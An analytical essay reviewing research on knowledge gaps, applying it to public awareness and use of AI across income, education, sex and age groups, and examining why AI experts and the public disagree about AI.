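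If education worked only by making people interested, the figure for education should have dropped to about zero. It fell by less than that, and much of the drop probably came from holding earlier knowledge constant, which has little to do with interest. This counts against interest alone explaining the gap. Schooling and interest seem to contribute separately, at least for a complicated subject like climate politics. The study did not test whether education mattered less among people who cared more, so it neither supports nor rules out the motivation-contingency model.

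### Television, newspapers and the internet

Interest can only help people who have something to learn from, and the medium affects what they come across. In *Citizens, Knowledge, and the Information Environment*, Jerit, Barabas and Bolsen compared Americans' knowledge of nearly 50 political issues with how much the media had covered each one. They found that newspaper coverage taught educated people more than it taught others, while television coverage helped the least educated almost as much as the most educated.

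A Dutch study has a better design, because it followed the same people and asked about facts that nobody could have known at the start. Boukes and Vliegenthart (2019), in *The Knowledge Gap Hypothesis Across Modality*, surveyed people in February, April and June 2015. The February survey asked how often people used particular television programmes, newspapers and news sites. The April and June surveys asked about recent events, such as which government-owned bank had got into trouble over its directors' bonuses. People's news habits in February could affect whether they knew these answers in April, but not the other way round.

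People who used more news learnt more, whether from television, newspapers or news sites. Television news helped less educated people more than the more educated. Newspapers and news sites helped both groups about equally, although the researchers had expected newspapers to favour the more educated.

The television effect is small. Each round of the survey had two new questions, and people one standard deviation above the average in education gained about 0.08 more correct answers per round than people of average education. Among people who watched one standard deviation more television news than average, or about five more programmes a week, that advantage was about 0.01 smaller. The result is also fragile. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a method that depends less on how the data are distributed, they found that chance alone would produce such an effect about one time in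 ten. The people who completed all three rounds were 61 years old on average, so the study provides little evidence about the young.

Still, less educated people in the Netherlands watched more television news than more educated people did, and used newspapers and news sites less. A medium can narrow the gap simply because less informed people use it.

That may matter more than anything about moving pictures. Boukes and Vliegenthart cite an experiment in which people learnt about equally well from the same content on television, in a newspaper and online. But in *Knowledge acquisition gaps*, a South Korean experiment with 123 people, less educated participants learnt more from a newspaper than from online news, while more educated ones learnt equally well from both. One possible reason is that a printed page shows readers what the editors thought important, whereas a website leaves them to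 choose more for themselves. With so few participants, though, the result is only tentative.

More choice can also widen gaps between people who like news and people who don't. The political scientist Markus Prior studied this as cable television and the internet were spreading in the United States. His *Efficient Choice, Inefficient Democracy?* (2001) used surveys from 1996 and 2000 to compare people who preferred entertainment with people who preferred news. Those who preferred entertainment knew less about their member of Congress, but only among people with access to the new media. Access did not appear to go with greater knowledge among those who preferred news. So the new media seem to have widened the gap by letting some people avoid the news rather than by teaching others more. When there were only a few channels, people who turned on the television at six o'clock probably saw the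 news whether they wanted to or not.

The browsing records that Wirz and colleagues collected in Germany and Switzerland likewise pointed to what people choose to read rather than how well they learn from it. But such records cannot rule out a lack of skill. Someone who avoids long articles because they find them tiring to read looks uninterested in the records, and so could someone who works long hours.

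Boukes and Vliegenthart found only a very weak correlation (.07) between education and visits to news sites, which seems at odds with the browsing records. They relied on self-reported habits, which people may misremember, and the studies covered different countries and times. According to *The diploma divide continues to grow*, a commentary that draws on the Reuters Institute's surveys of news use, people with limited education were only slightly less likely than the general public to go directly to news sites or apps in 2016, and they reported only slightly less interest in news. Both differences had grown by 2025. If interest and schooling increasingly go together, it will become harder to tell which of them causes the gap, and the gap will probably grow.

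*Do people learn about politics on social media?*, which covers 76 studies, found no learning from ordinary use of social media, even though it might be expected to bring news to people who don't look for it. Experiments found small gains, probably because an experimenter can make sure that people see a post. The results were much the same across platforms, countries and periods.

These studies suggest that the medium matters mostly because it determines how easily people can avoid a subject. Schooling still helps, especially with difficult material. But there is only weak evidence that less educated people cannot learn from the news they see, so it is reasonable to expect gaps to narrow when people have a strong reason to pay attention.

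### Two predictions about AI

The following are predictions drawn from research on other subjects, not findings about AI.

AI might first become a local issue, as when a company proposes a large data centre outside a small town and residents argue for a year about electricity prices, water, noise and jobs. The gap in knowledge of the project between more and less educated residents should then narrow, because the argument lasts, almost everybody has a stake in it, and people discuss it at work and in shops. The gap should narrow less in a big city, where most residents live far from the site and follow different news. A new gap should open between people who expect the project to affect them and people who don't.

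A dispute over jobs should work similarly, except that the people with a reason to learn would share an occupation more than a place. Call-centre workers whose employer is testing an AI replacement would probably learn what it can do faster than many graduates in safer jobs. They would have less reason to learn how the AI company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and the residents near the data centre would have hardly any. People could therefore become well informed about the issues in a local conflict while learning almost nothing about frontier AI safety.

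This prediction could fail in several ways. The opponents might mostly be educated people who distrust the authorities, as in Fredin's school controversy, and pull further ahead. The local newspaper might avoid offending a large future taxpayer. The political parties might take sides, leading people to answer factual questions according to their loyalties. A researcher could test the prediction by questioning people in the town and in a similar town without a project, before the proposal became public and again a year later. If the education gap grew more in the town with the quarrel, the prediction would be wrong, at least for that town.

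If AI instead remains a specialist subject that people mostly read about online, interest should divide people more than schooling does. A programmer without a degree who reads about new models every evening should soon know more than a history professor who doesn't. The education gap should also grow, but more slowly, and mainly because educated people choose to read more about AI. Among people who read the same amount, schooling should make a smaller difference, though probably still some.

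A survey's findings would also depend on how hard its questions were. Because of the ceiling effect, easy questions could show the gap between enthusiasts and everyone else closing, while hard questions given to the same people in the same year showed it growing.

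## Is knowledge of AI becoming more unequal among the public?

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults every year since 2022 how much they have heard or read about AI. The share who answered "a lot" rose from 26 per cent in December 2022 to 47 per cent in June 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 people, reports that it was 48 per cent in February 2026. Over the same period, the share who had heard nothing fell from 15 per cent to 3 per cent.

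Awareness has therefore spread to almost everyone, but in 2026 it still rose with income.

| February 2026 | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot about AI | 44% | 47% | 60% |
| Had heard a lot about chatbots | 36% | 44% | 59% |
| Ever use a chatbot | 41% | 49% | 66% |

Pew counts a family as upper-income if its income is more than double the median, and lower-income if it is less than two-thirds of the median, after adjusting for household size and local prices. For a family of three, the cutoffs were about $155,600 and $51,900 a year.

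The difference between the highest and lowest groups is 16 points for AI in general, 23 for chatbots and 25 for using a chatbot. The gap is wider for chatbots, the newer and more specific subject. These figures cover only one month, so they don't show whether the gaps are growing or shrinking.

### The same groups in 2022 and now

For AI in general, earlier survey data are available for comparison. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) breaks down the December 2022 answers of 11,004 adults by income, education, sex and age. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* gives figures by education for June 2025.

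The table below gives each gap in percentage points and as an odds ratio. The odds are the share of people who have heard a lot about AI divided by the share who haven't. In 2026 the odds were 1.5 in upper-income families (60% to 40%) and 0.79 in lower-income ones (44% to 56%). Dividing 1.5 by 0.79 gives an odds ratio of 1.9, and a ratio of 1 would mean no gap. An odds ratio is useful here because, unlike a ratio of percentages, it shows an equally large gap whether one counts the people who have heard a lot or the people who haven't.

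| Had heard a lot about AI | December 2022 | Latest | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower income | 37% and 20% | 60% and 44% (2026) | 17, then 16 | 2.3, then 1.9 |
| Postgraduate degree and high school or less | 37% and 19% | 60% and 38% (2025) | 18, then 22 | 2.5, then 2.4 |
| Men and women | 37% and 17% | 55% and 41% (2026) | 20, then 14 | 2.9, then 1.8 |
| Under 30 and 65 or over | 33% and 19% | 61% and 36% (2026) | 14, then 25 | 2.1, then 2.8 |

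The gaps by income and education have changed little. The education gap grew by four points but shrank slightly when measured as an odds ratio. Sampling error is too large to read much into either gap's change. The margins of error for these groups were about three points in 2022, and the later surveys had less than half as many respondents. A change in either gap would have to reach roughly six or seven points to be distinguishable from chance.

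The gap between men and women shrank by six points, and the gap between young and old grew by eleven. Both changes are notable, since Pew's published margins of error for these groups in both years imply thresholds of about four points for sex and about seven for age.

Between 2022 and 2026, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by 20 points in middle-income families, compared with 24 in lower-income families and 23 in upper-income ones. Lower-income people went from 7 points behind the middle group to 3, while upper-income people went from 10 points ahead of it to 13. Both changes could be due to chance. If they are real, the main gap in awareness is now between upper-income people and everyone else.

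Until 2026, Pew introduced its question by telling people that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", with recognising speech or pictures as examples. It then dropped this introduction. A person who thinks of AI as chatbots might answer differently after hearing it described as picture recognition, and such people may be more common in some groups than in others. This weakens the income comparison but not the education comparison, which uses the old wording in both years. The findings on sex and age don't depend on the change either, because by June 2025, under the old wording, the gap between men and women had already narrowed to 12 points and the gap between young and old had widened to 30.

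(Pew also began to interview some people by telephone in 2024. In February 2026 they were 189 of the 5,119, too few to make much difference.)

The income gap in whether people have heard of AI at all has mostly closed. In 2022, 25 per cent of lower-income adults and 4 per cent of upper-income adults had heard nothing at all about AI. By 2026, those figures were 6 and 1 per cent. This is a ceiling effect, since almost everyone in the upper-income group had already heard of AI in 2022. Meanwhile, 20 per cent of lower-income adults and 4 per cent of upper-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, a newer subject, which is a gap similar to the one for AI in 2022.

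ChatGPT may have gone through a similar process, but the published figures don't match well enough to tell. In Pew's first ChatGPT survey, in March 2023, almost 80 per cent of people with a postgraduate degree had heard at least a little about it, compared with 41 per cent of people with a high school education or less, as TechSpot reported. Two years later, Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* reported only that majorities at every level of education had heard at least a little. About half of those with a postgraduate degree had heard a lot, compared with 19 per cent of those with a high school education or less. Both surveys asked the same question, but the 2023 figures count everyone who had heard at least a little and the later ones count only those who had heard a lot, so the two gaps can't be compared.

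In 2022, at least, how much people had heard about AI varied more with their interest in technology than with their income or schooling. Kennedy and colleagues asked people how well "enjoying new technology" described them. Among those who answered "extremely" or "very well", 38 per cent had heard a lot about AI, compared with 11 per cent of those who answered "not too well" or "not at all well". The 27-point gap fits the view that people learn mostly about what they care about, but hearing a lot about AI might also lead some people to enjoy new technology.

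### Who uses chatbots, and how often

Using chatbots is not the same as being aware of AI, but it gives people a chance to find out what the tools can and can't do. Women have nearly caught up with men in chatbot use. In August 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. By February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 50 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women were using one.

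A change in Pew's wording may explain part of the narrowing gap between men and women. In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026 it asked everyone whether they "ever use" one. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could truthfully answer yes to the old question and no to the new one. If more men than women had done so, the gap would have shrunk without any woman taking up a chatbot. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because use in the whole population rose from 33 to 49 per cent.

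Surveys with unchanged wording show the same trend. The *AI Adoption Report* (2025) from NORC, an American research organisation, found that the share of people using AI in their personal lives rose by 13 percentage points among women and 8 among men between April and August 2025.

But a gap in frequent use remains. In 2026, 27 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women used chatbots every day. That is about 54 per cent of male users and 43 per cent of female users. Men were also more likely to have heard a lot about chatbots (48 per cent, compared with 38 per cent of women). Gottfried and colleagues give no earlier figures for daily use, so we can't tell from their data whether that gap is growing or shrinking.

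Figures for ChatGPT by age, from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), cover four years.

| Share who use ChatGPT | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| Aged 65 or over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |
| Gap in points | 29 | 37 | 48 | 42 |
| Odds ratio | 12 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

From 2023 to 2025, the gap between the two age groups grew by 19 points, while the odds ratio stayed at about 12. This would be expected if ChatGPT were spreading at a similar pace in both groups but had started much later in the older one. People aged 50 to 64 also seem to have started late. In 2026, 37 per cent of them used ChatGPT, a level that people under 30 had reached between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

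The gap fell on both measures in 2026 because use nearly stopped growing among young people. Pew also changed this question that year from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use", so young people who had tried ChatGPT and stopped using it may account for some of the apparent levelling off.

Chatbot use among the young may level off well below 100 per cent, because many people who don't use chatbots don't want to. Of the non-users in the 2026 survey, 60 per cent gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54 per cent worried about what would happen to their personal information and 45 per cent didn't trust the answers. Only 29 per cent said a major reason was not knowing how to use a chatbot. The gap in use therefore partly reflects preference, and some non-users may understand chatbots well.

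NORC's two surveys suggest that poorer people are catching up with richer people in using AI. In August 2025, about 47 per cent of people with incomes under $30,000 used AI in their personal lives, up 15 points from April. Among people with incomes of $100,000 or more, 68 per cent did, up 6 points. These figures imply that the gap between the two groups shrank from 30 points to 21 in four months. Daily use hardly differed by income in August, at 16 per cent in the lowest group and 19 per cent in the highest.

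There are reasons not to rely on this result. NORC surveyed only about 1,200 people each time, and if the four income groups were of similar size, chance alone could move the measured change in the gap by about 11 points either way. The results by education are also odd. NORC describes growth as strongest at both ends of the education scale, but its chart shows personal use falling by 3 points among people who did not finish high school and rising by 17 among those who finished high school and went no further. NORC also reports that use at work rose by 9 points overall but by only 5 among men and 5 among women, which cannot all be right.

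The education gap in AI use at work seems to be growing. The Spokesman-Review (2025) reported on two Pew surveys of workers. Among those with at least a bachelor's degree, the share who did at least some of their work with AI rose from 20 per cent in October 2024 to 28 per cent in September 2025. Among those with less education, it rose from 13 to 16 per cent. The gap grew from 7 points to 12, and the odds ratio from 1.7 to 2.0. The second survey had 8,750 respondents, so the increase is less likely to be due to chance than NORC's results are.

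A plausible reason is that graduates more often have desk jobs, where a chatbot can draft a letter or check a spreadsheet. If so, the difference comes more from the kind of work than the ability to learn. It could still lead to a difference in knowledge later, because people who use AI all day with colleagues who do the same will probably notice more of what it can do.

None of these questions can detect the gap between people who work with the strongest AI tools and people who don't. Asking whether someone has ever used a chatbot counts a programmer who has several AI agents running all day the same as someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes. In February 2026, 24 per cent of adults used chatbots daily and 4 per cent almost constantly, but Pew did not ask which version they used or whether they paid for it. When it asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent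 mentioned chatbots, 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned AI agents, which were already central to how AI companies and heavy users worked. Some people may know about agents without thinking of them first.

### Hearing about AI and knowing about it

A person can hear about AI every day and learn very little. In December 2022, Pew asked people how much they had heard about AI and also tested their knowledge of it, so the two measures can be compared.

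The test had six multiple-choice questions on where people encounter AI in daily life, with "not sure" as an option. One asked which of four things an email service does with AI, and 51 per cent correctly chose filtering spam. On the easiest question, about health products, 68 per cent correctly chose fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep over thermometers, home COVID-19 tests and blood oxygen monitors.

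On average, people who had heard a lot about AI got 4.7 questions right, those who had heard a little got 3.8, and those who had heard nothing got 1.4. Guessing at random among the four answers would give an average of 1.5. How much people have heard about AI is therefore some indication of how much they know. But fewer than half of those who had heard a lot got everything right, and 13 per cent got no more than two.

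Comparisons between groups are where awareness becomes really misleading.

| December 2022 | Had heard a lot about AI | Got all six questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Upper income | 37% | 52% |
| Lower income | 20% | 15% |
| Postgraduate degree | 37% | 53% |
| High school or less | 19% | 14% |
| Men | 37% | 38% |
| Women | 17% | 23% |
| White adults | 24% | 34% |
| Black adults | 28% | 14% |

The groups that differed most in awareness of AI were not the ones that differed most in knowledge of it. The awareness gap between men and women (20 points) was slightly larger than the gap between income groups (17 points), but on the test the income gap was 37 points and the gender gap was 15. Black adults were slightly more likely than white adults to have heard a lot about AI, but less than half as likely to get full marks on the test.

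Tests also have biases. Kennedy and colleagues note that women chose "not sure" more often than men on every question. Someone who guesses will sometimes be right, and so score higher than someone who knows equally little but answers "not sure". Part of the gap between men's and women's scores may therefore be a difference in willingness to guess.

The steady income gap in awareness since 2022 is therefore weak evidence of how the gap in knowledge has changed, which could have widened or narrowed. The meaning of "a lot" may also have shifted. Someone who had read three articles about AI in 2022 might have felt they had heard a lot, while someone who hears about AI every week in 2026 might say "a little" because their colleagues talk about it every day. If educated people now compare themselves with better-informed acquaintances, their answers would understate how much they have learnt.

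Surveys of how often people interact with AI have a related problem, because people who don't know that their spam filter uses AI will report less contact than they have. In 2022, 39 per cent of people with a postgraduate degree and 18 per cent of those with a high school education or less said they interacted with AI at least several times a day. In June 2025 the figures were 46 and 20 per cent. The gap grew from 21 points to 26, but the increase could be due to chance. Some of the gap is in recognising AI rather than in contact with it, since in 2022, 44 per cent of people who did well on the test reported such frequent contact, compared with 12 per cent of those who did badly.

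Repeating the 2022 test today would be of limited help. More than half of people with a postgraduate degree already got full marks, so a ceiling effect would be likely. Kennedy and colleagues found that the test was most precise for people with slightly below-average knowledge and comparatively imprecise for those who knew most. The test is also dated. Pew conducted it within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and none of its questions covered what such a model gets wrong or how its developers test it.

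Pew asked harder questions in a 2023 quiz on digital topics. According to Construction Reporter's *A College Degree May Make It Easier to Grasp the Basics*, 42 per cent of people knew what a deepfake is (a realistic image, video or recording of something that never happened). Only 32 per cent knew that a model like the one behind ChatGPT produces its answers from patterns of words in existing text. More educated people did better. The questions differed from those of 2022, so the two quizzes can't show a trend.

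Researchers studying AI knowledge have mostly tried to explain the gap rather than track it over time. Li, Xu, Zheng and Sun (2024) surveyed 965 American adults and found that exposure to social media did not change the gap in AI knowledge between people of higher and lower status. This is evidence against the hope that social media will narrow the gap, and it is consistent with the research that found no political learning from ordinary social media use. But a single survey can't show whether the gap was growing.

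Newer tests of AI knowledge are better designed, but the one Zhang and colleagues gave to teachers in Taiwan can't replace a repeated test of the general public.

The surveys probably also understate the gap. Only about 3 per cent of the people Pew tries to recruit answer a given survey. Pew weights the results to match the population's levels of education, but it can't fully correct for the possibility that people with little schooling who answer surveys follow the news more closely than those who don't. Since the response rate was about as low in 2022, this should distort the size of the gap more than its trend.

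The claim that public knowledge of AI is becoming more unequal is unproven for the United States. Richer and more educated people did much better on a simple test in 2022, and they were still clearly more aware of AI three years later. But awareness rose by about as much in lower-income families as in upper-income ones, which we wouldn't expect if heavy news coverage were steadily widening the gap between them. The evidence of a widening gap is strongest between young and old. The gap in AI use at work between graduates and other workers also appears to have grown over a single year. We can't tell from these figures whether graduates have moved further ahead since 2022 in what they actually know about AI.

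## Do insiders and the public disagree about AI because the public knows less?

In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found the experts much more hopeful about AI than the public. The table below also includes some figures from these surveys as reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI.

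| Answers in 2024 | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally more than harm them | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
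| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

Stanford HAI exaggerates when it writes in its summary that experts and the public disagree "on nearly everything about AI's future" except elections and personal relationships. Both groups want more control, and similar shares were very worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70 per cent of experts and 66 per cent of the public) and about biased decisions (55 per cent of each). A Pew researcher quoted in *What Do You Think About AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, said that 56 per cent of experts and 58 per cent of the public feared the government would regulate AI too little. The groups did differ on personal relationships, which Stanford HAI lists as an area of agreement, with 22 per cent of experts but only 7 per cent of the public expecting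 a positive effect.

Pew's experts were people living in the United States who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Because nobody has a full list of AI experts, Pew could not adjust the sample to match the profession, and the figures describe only the people who answered. These experts were not necessarily insiders, and Pew did not report separately on staff of frontier AI companies. The closest group with separate figures is experts at private companies of any kind.

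The expert figures are also old. The experts answered between August and October 2024, before any of the 2026 models existed, but Stanford HAI still relied on their answers in 2026. Experts may have become more hopeful or more frightened since then. The public's mood has hardly changed. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, but the share who expected fewer jobs had risen to 71 per cent.

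There are newer figures on what experts predict, but not on how they feel. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and members of the public to forecast AI's progress. According to Stanford HAI, when their forecasts of AI's abilities differed, the public expected slower progress 71 per cent of the time. The typical expert thought AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's figure was 10 per cent. (Stanford HAI's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80 per cent, but this must be a mistake, since its text gives 18 and puts the difference at 8.2 points.) But the public gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2030, which AI has since done.

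*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern of disagreement and agreement when it compared more than 4,000 researchers in 92 countries, surveyed in the summer of 2024, with members of the British public surveyed in 2023. Fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Only about 5 per cent of the researchers invited completed the survey, and the two groups mostly live in different countries, so small differences between them mean little. But if the public disagrees because it knows less, that ignorance must somehow make people less hopeful about AI's benefits without much changing which dangers they choose.

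### Different experience of AI

Andrej Karpathy argued in April 2026 that people disagree about what AI can do because they have used different AI and are describing what they have seen. He complained that one group judged AI by a single free session with ChatGPT. The other group paid for the newest AI agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, gives the example of ChatGPT's voice mode. In April 2026 it ran on a much older and weaker model, which gave April 2024 as the date its knowledge ended, although people might expect the spoken version to be the smartest.

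Karpathy also explained why AI has improved fastest at programming. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. A computer can run a program and check whether it passes its tests, so it can grade a huge number of attempts without human help. Nobody has an equally reliable way to grade writing such as a letter of condolence. Businesses also pay well for programming, so AI companies assign more people to improving it.

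Karpathy had changed his own mind only recently. In October 2025 he said of AI agents that "they just don't work" and that solving their problems would take about a decade. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. The reversal was only partial because, as Willison points out, in October Karpathy meant an agent that could do the job of an employee. But he had also found coding agents unhelpful for a project of his own that autumn. Someone who stopped following AI in October 2025 could have agreed with a leading expert at the time and been out of date by spring.

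Few people have the experience that changed his mind. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about one in 18. It gave no number for people who run coding agents, calling them only "a fraction of that fraction". METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI can do, estimated early in the year that one such agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4 per cent of the changes to code on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. That figure doesn't show how many people use Claude Code, because one person running several agents can produce a great many changes.

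Experts and the public seem to get different results from AI. In the 2024 surveys, 98 per cent of experts but only a third of the public had ever used a chatbot. Among those who had, 61 per cent of experts and 33 per cent of the public found it extremely or very helpful. Experts may have used better models, asked better questions, or had more work that suits a chatbot.

But Karpathy's argument is about what AI can do, and most of Pew's questions were about whether AI will be good for people. Someone who thinks AI is a glitchy toy has little reason to fear it, but the American public is afraid of it, and 63 per cent told Gottfried and colleagues in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Wiblin that 36 per cent of the public thought people were making AI out to be a smaller deal than it was, and only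 21 per cent a bigger one. If more people watched an agent do a week's programming in an afternoon, some would be impressed, and others would start worrying about their jobs.

### Does ignorance cause distrust?

The deficit model holds that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it, and that explaining the science would win them over. O'Donovan and colleagues write that scientists and policymakers have often explained distrust this way, and that social research has found the explanation flawed. A researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies data and AI, told Communications of the ACM that AI researchers still assume people distrust AI because they know too little about it. But the institute's own surveys suggest that people can understand what AI might mean for society without knowing the technical details.

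The model predicts that people who know more about AI should be less negative about it. Pew's February 2026 survey allows a rough test, because Gottfried and colleagues break down opinions by how much people had heard about AI.

| Expected effect of AI on society over 20 years | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot about AI | 20% | 32% | 39% | 8% |
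| Had heard a little | 13% | 31% | 41% | 16% |
| Had heard nothing | 10% | 14% | 25% | 50% |

People who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be positive than people who had heard a little, but almost as likely to be negative. The main difference was that fewer of them were unsure. The same was true of AI's effect on people's own lives. 29 per cent of those who had heard a lot and 17 per cent of those who had heard a little expected a positive effect, while 31 per cent of each group expected a negative one. People who had heard nothing were the least negative, but there were only 127 of them and half had no opinion.

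If everyone had heard a lot about AI and answered like the people who already have, the share of adults expecting it to have a positive effect on society would rise from 16 to 20 per cent. That would close only about a tenth of the gap with experts, 56 per cent of whom expected a positive effect when asked a slightly different question two years earlier.

One weakness of that estimate is that people can hear a lot about AI without learning much. A survey that tested people's knowledge and asked for their opinions might find a stronger link. The responses of English-speaking Asian Americans give some reason to expect this. Of this group, 68 per cent had heard a lot about AI, and it was the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected AI to help them personally than to harm them, even when Pew allowed for age, sex, income and education. But something other than knowledge could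 explain this difference.

The trend over time is also evidence against the deficit model. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI nearly doubled between December 2022 and February 2026. Over almost the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 to 52 per cent. Nearly all of that increase came by August 2023, soon after chatbots became famous, and concern has stayed level since while awareness kept rising. AI also changed over these years, so people may have been reacting to those changes rather than to what they had learnt.

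Comparing young people with rich people is more revealing.

| February 2026 | Adults under 30 | Upper-income adults |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot about AI | 61% | 60% |
| Use a chatbot | 66% | 66% |
| Expect a positive effect on society | 14% | 23% |
| Expect a negative effect on society | 48% | 33% |

The two groups in the table are equally aware of AI and equally likely to use it, but they expect different things from it. Some people belong to both groups, which if anything makes the groups look more alike than they are. Adults under 30 were the most aware age group and also the most negative. The richer group may know more about AI in ways that neither question measured. It may also have less to fear, since people with savings and established careers can cope more easily with a change in the job market than someone looking for a first job.

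People who know less about AI may also be unaware of reasons to distrust it. The British researchers found that 61 per cent of people had heard of models like the one behind ChatGPT, but only 18 per cent knew that officials could use AI to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Learning about this use would not necessarily make the others trust AI more.

### Who gains, who pays and whom people trust

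AI experts have good reasons to be hopeful about what AI will do for them, since it is their profession and three-quarters of them expected to benefit from it. Only 25 per cent were very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 56 per cent of the public. A truck driver could know everything the experts know about AI and still be more worried than they are. In fact, 62 per cent of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public.

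Knowledge alone doesn't seem to settle the matter, because experts also disagree with each other. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, 63 per cent of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of women. That gap of 27 points is much wider than the 10 points between men and women in the public, and it is hard to attribute to ignorance, since all these experts worked on AI. The female experts were still more hopeful than the average member of the public, so expertise, or whatever leads people to become experts, does seem to go with optimism.

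Experts' confidence in AI companies also varied with where they worked. McClain and colleagues found that 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. In the British survey, too, researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. People may come to believe what suits their employer, or people who trust companies may be more likely to join them. Company staff may also know reassuring facts that outsiders don't, and neither survey can rule this out.

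People's trust in the authorities to regulate AI can depend on who is in power, so it can change without their learning anything about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the US presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Over the same period, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74 per cent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 per cent.

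Other disagreements are about values. About 70 per cent of Americans told Pew they were happy for AI to search for financial crimes, but 73 per cent said it should play no part in advising people about their faith. Learning how well a chatbot knows scripture would not settle whether it should give such advice. In the 2024 surveys, the public was also more worried than the experts about AI weakening the connections between people (57 per cent against 37). Wiblin, who talks mainly to people who work on AI, said that he partly shared such worries but would not put them first. He used AI for hours every day and felt more mentally active than ever. He became more sympathetic when he imagined a child growing up and never having to do difficult things without help.

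### Do the experts judge AI correctly?

The argument so far has used the experts' opinion as the standard for explaining why the public disagrees. But experts could be wrong, and using AI heavily does not necessarily make people good at judging it.

In the first half of 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster (Dubach, 2026).

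The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original programmers took 18 per cent less time and the new ones 4 per cent less, though the margins of error for both groups include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks where it would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

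METR still warns that people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be unreliable. The programmers in the first trial worked in the field where AI is strongest, used it on code they knew well and could time themselves, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. People who tell the public how productive AI has made them could also be misjudging its effect, even if AI now does help them.

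Experts can also go wrong by trusting benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the two best models averaged 65 per cent when graded by the standards Epoch expects of human work. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two had roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

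Hong and colleagues explain why benchmark scores can make AI look more useful than it is. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for them. Karpathy's argument suggests that programmers could be misled in a similar way. If models improve fastest at work that a computer can check, programmers see AI at its best and may expect too much of it elsewhere.

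Epoch's test is also limited because it covers only a few tasks at one research organisation, and the organisation was judging whether AI could do its own staff's jobs. A model that can't match a good employee may still be very useful to that employee. Someone who thinks AI produces only nonsense is therefore further from the truth than someone who thinks it is nearly ready to replace a researcher.

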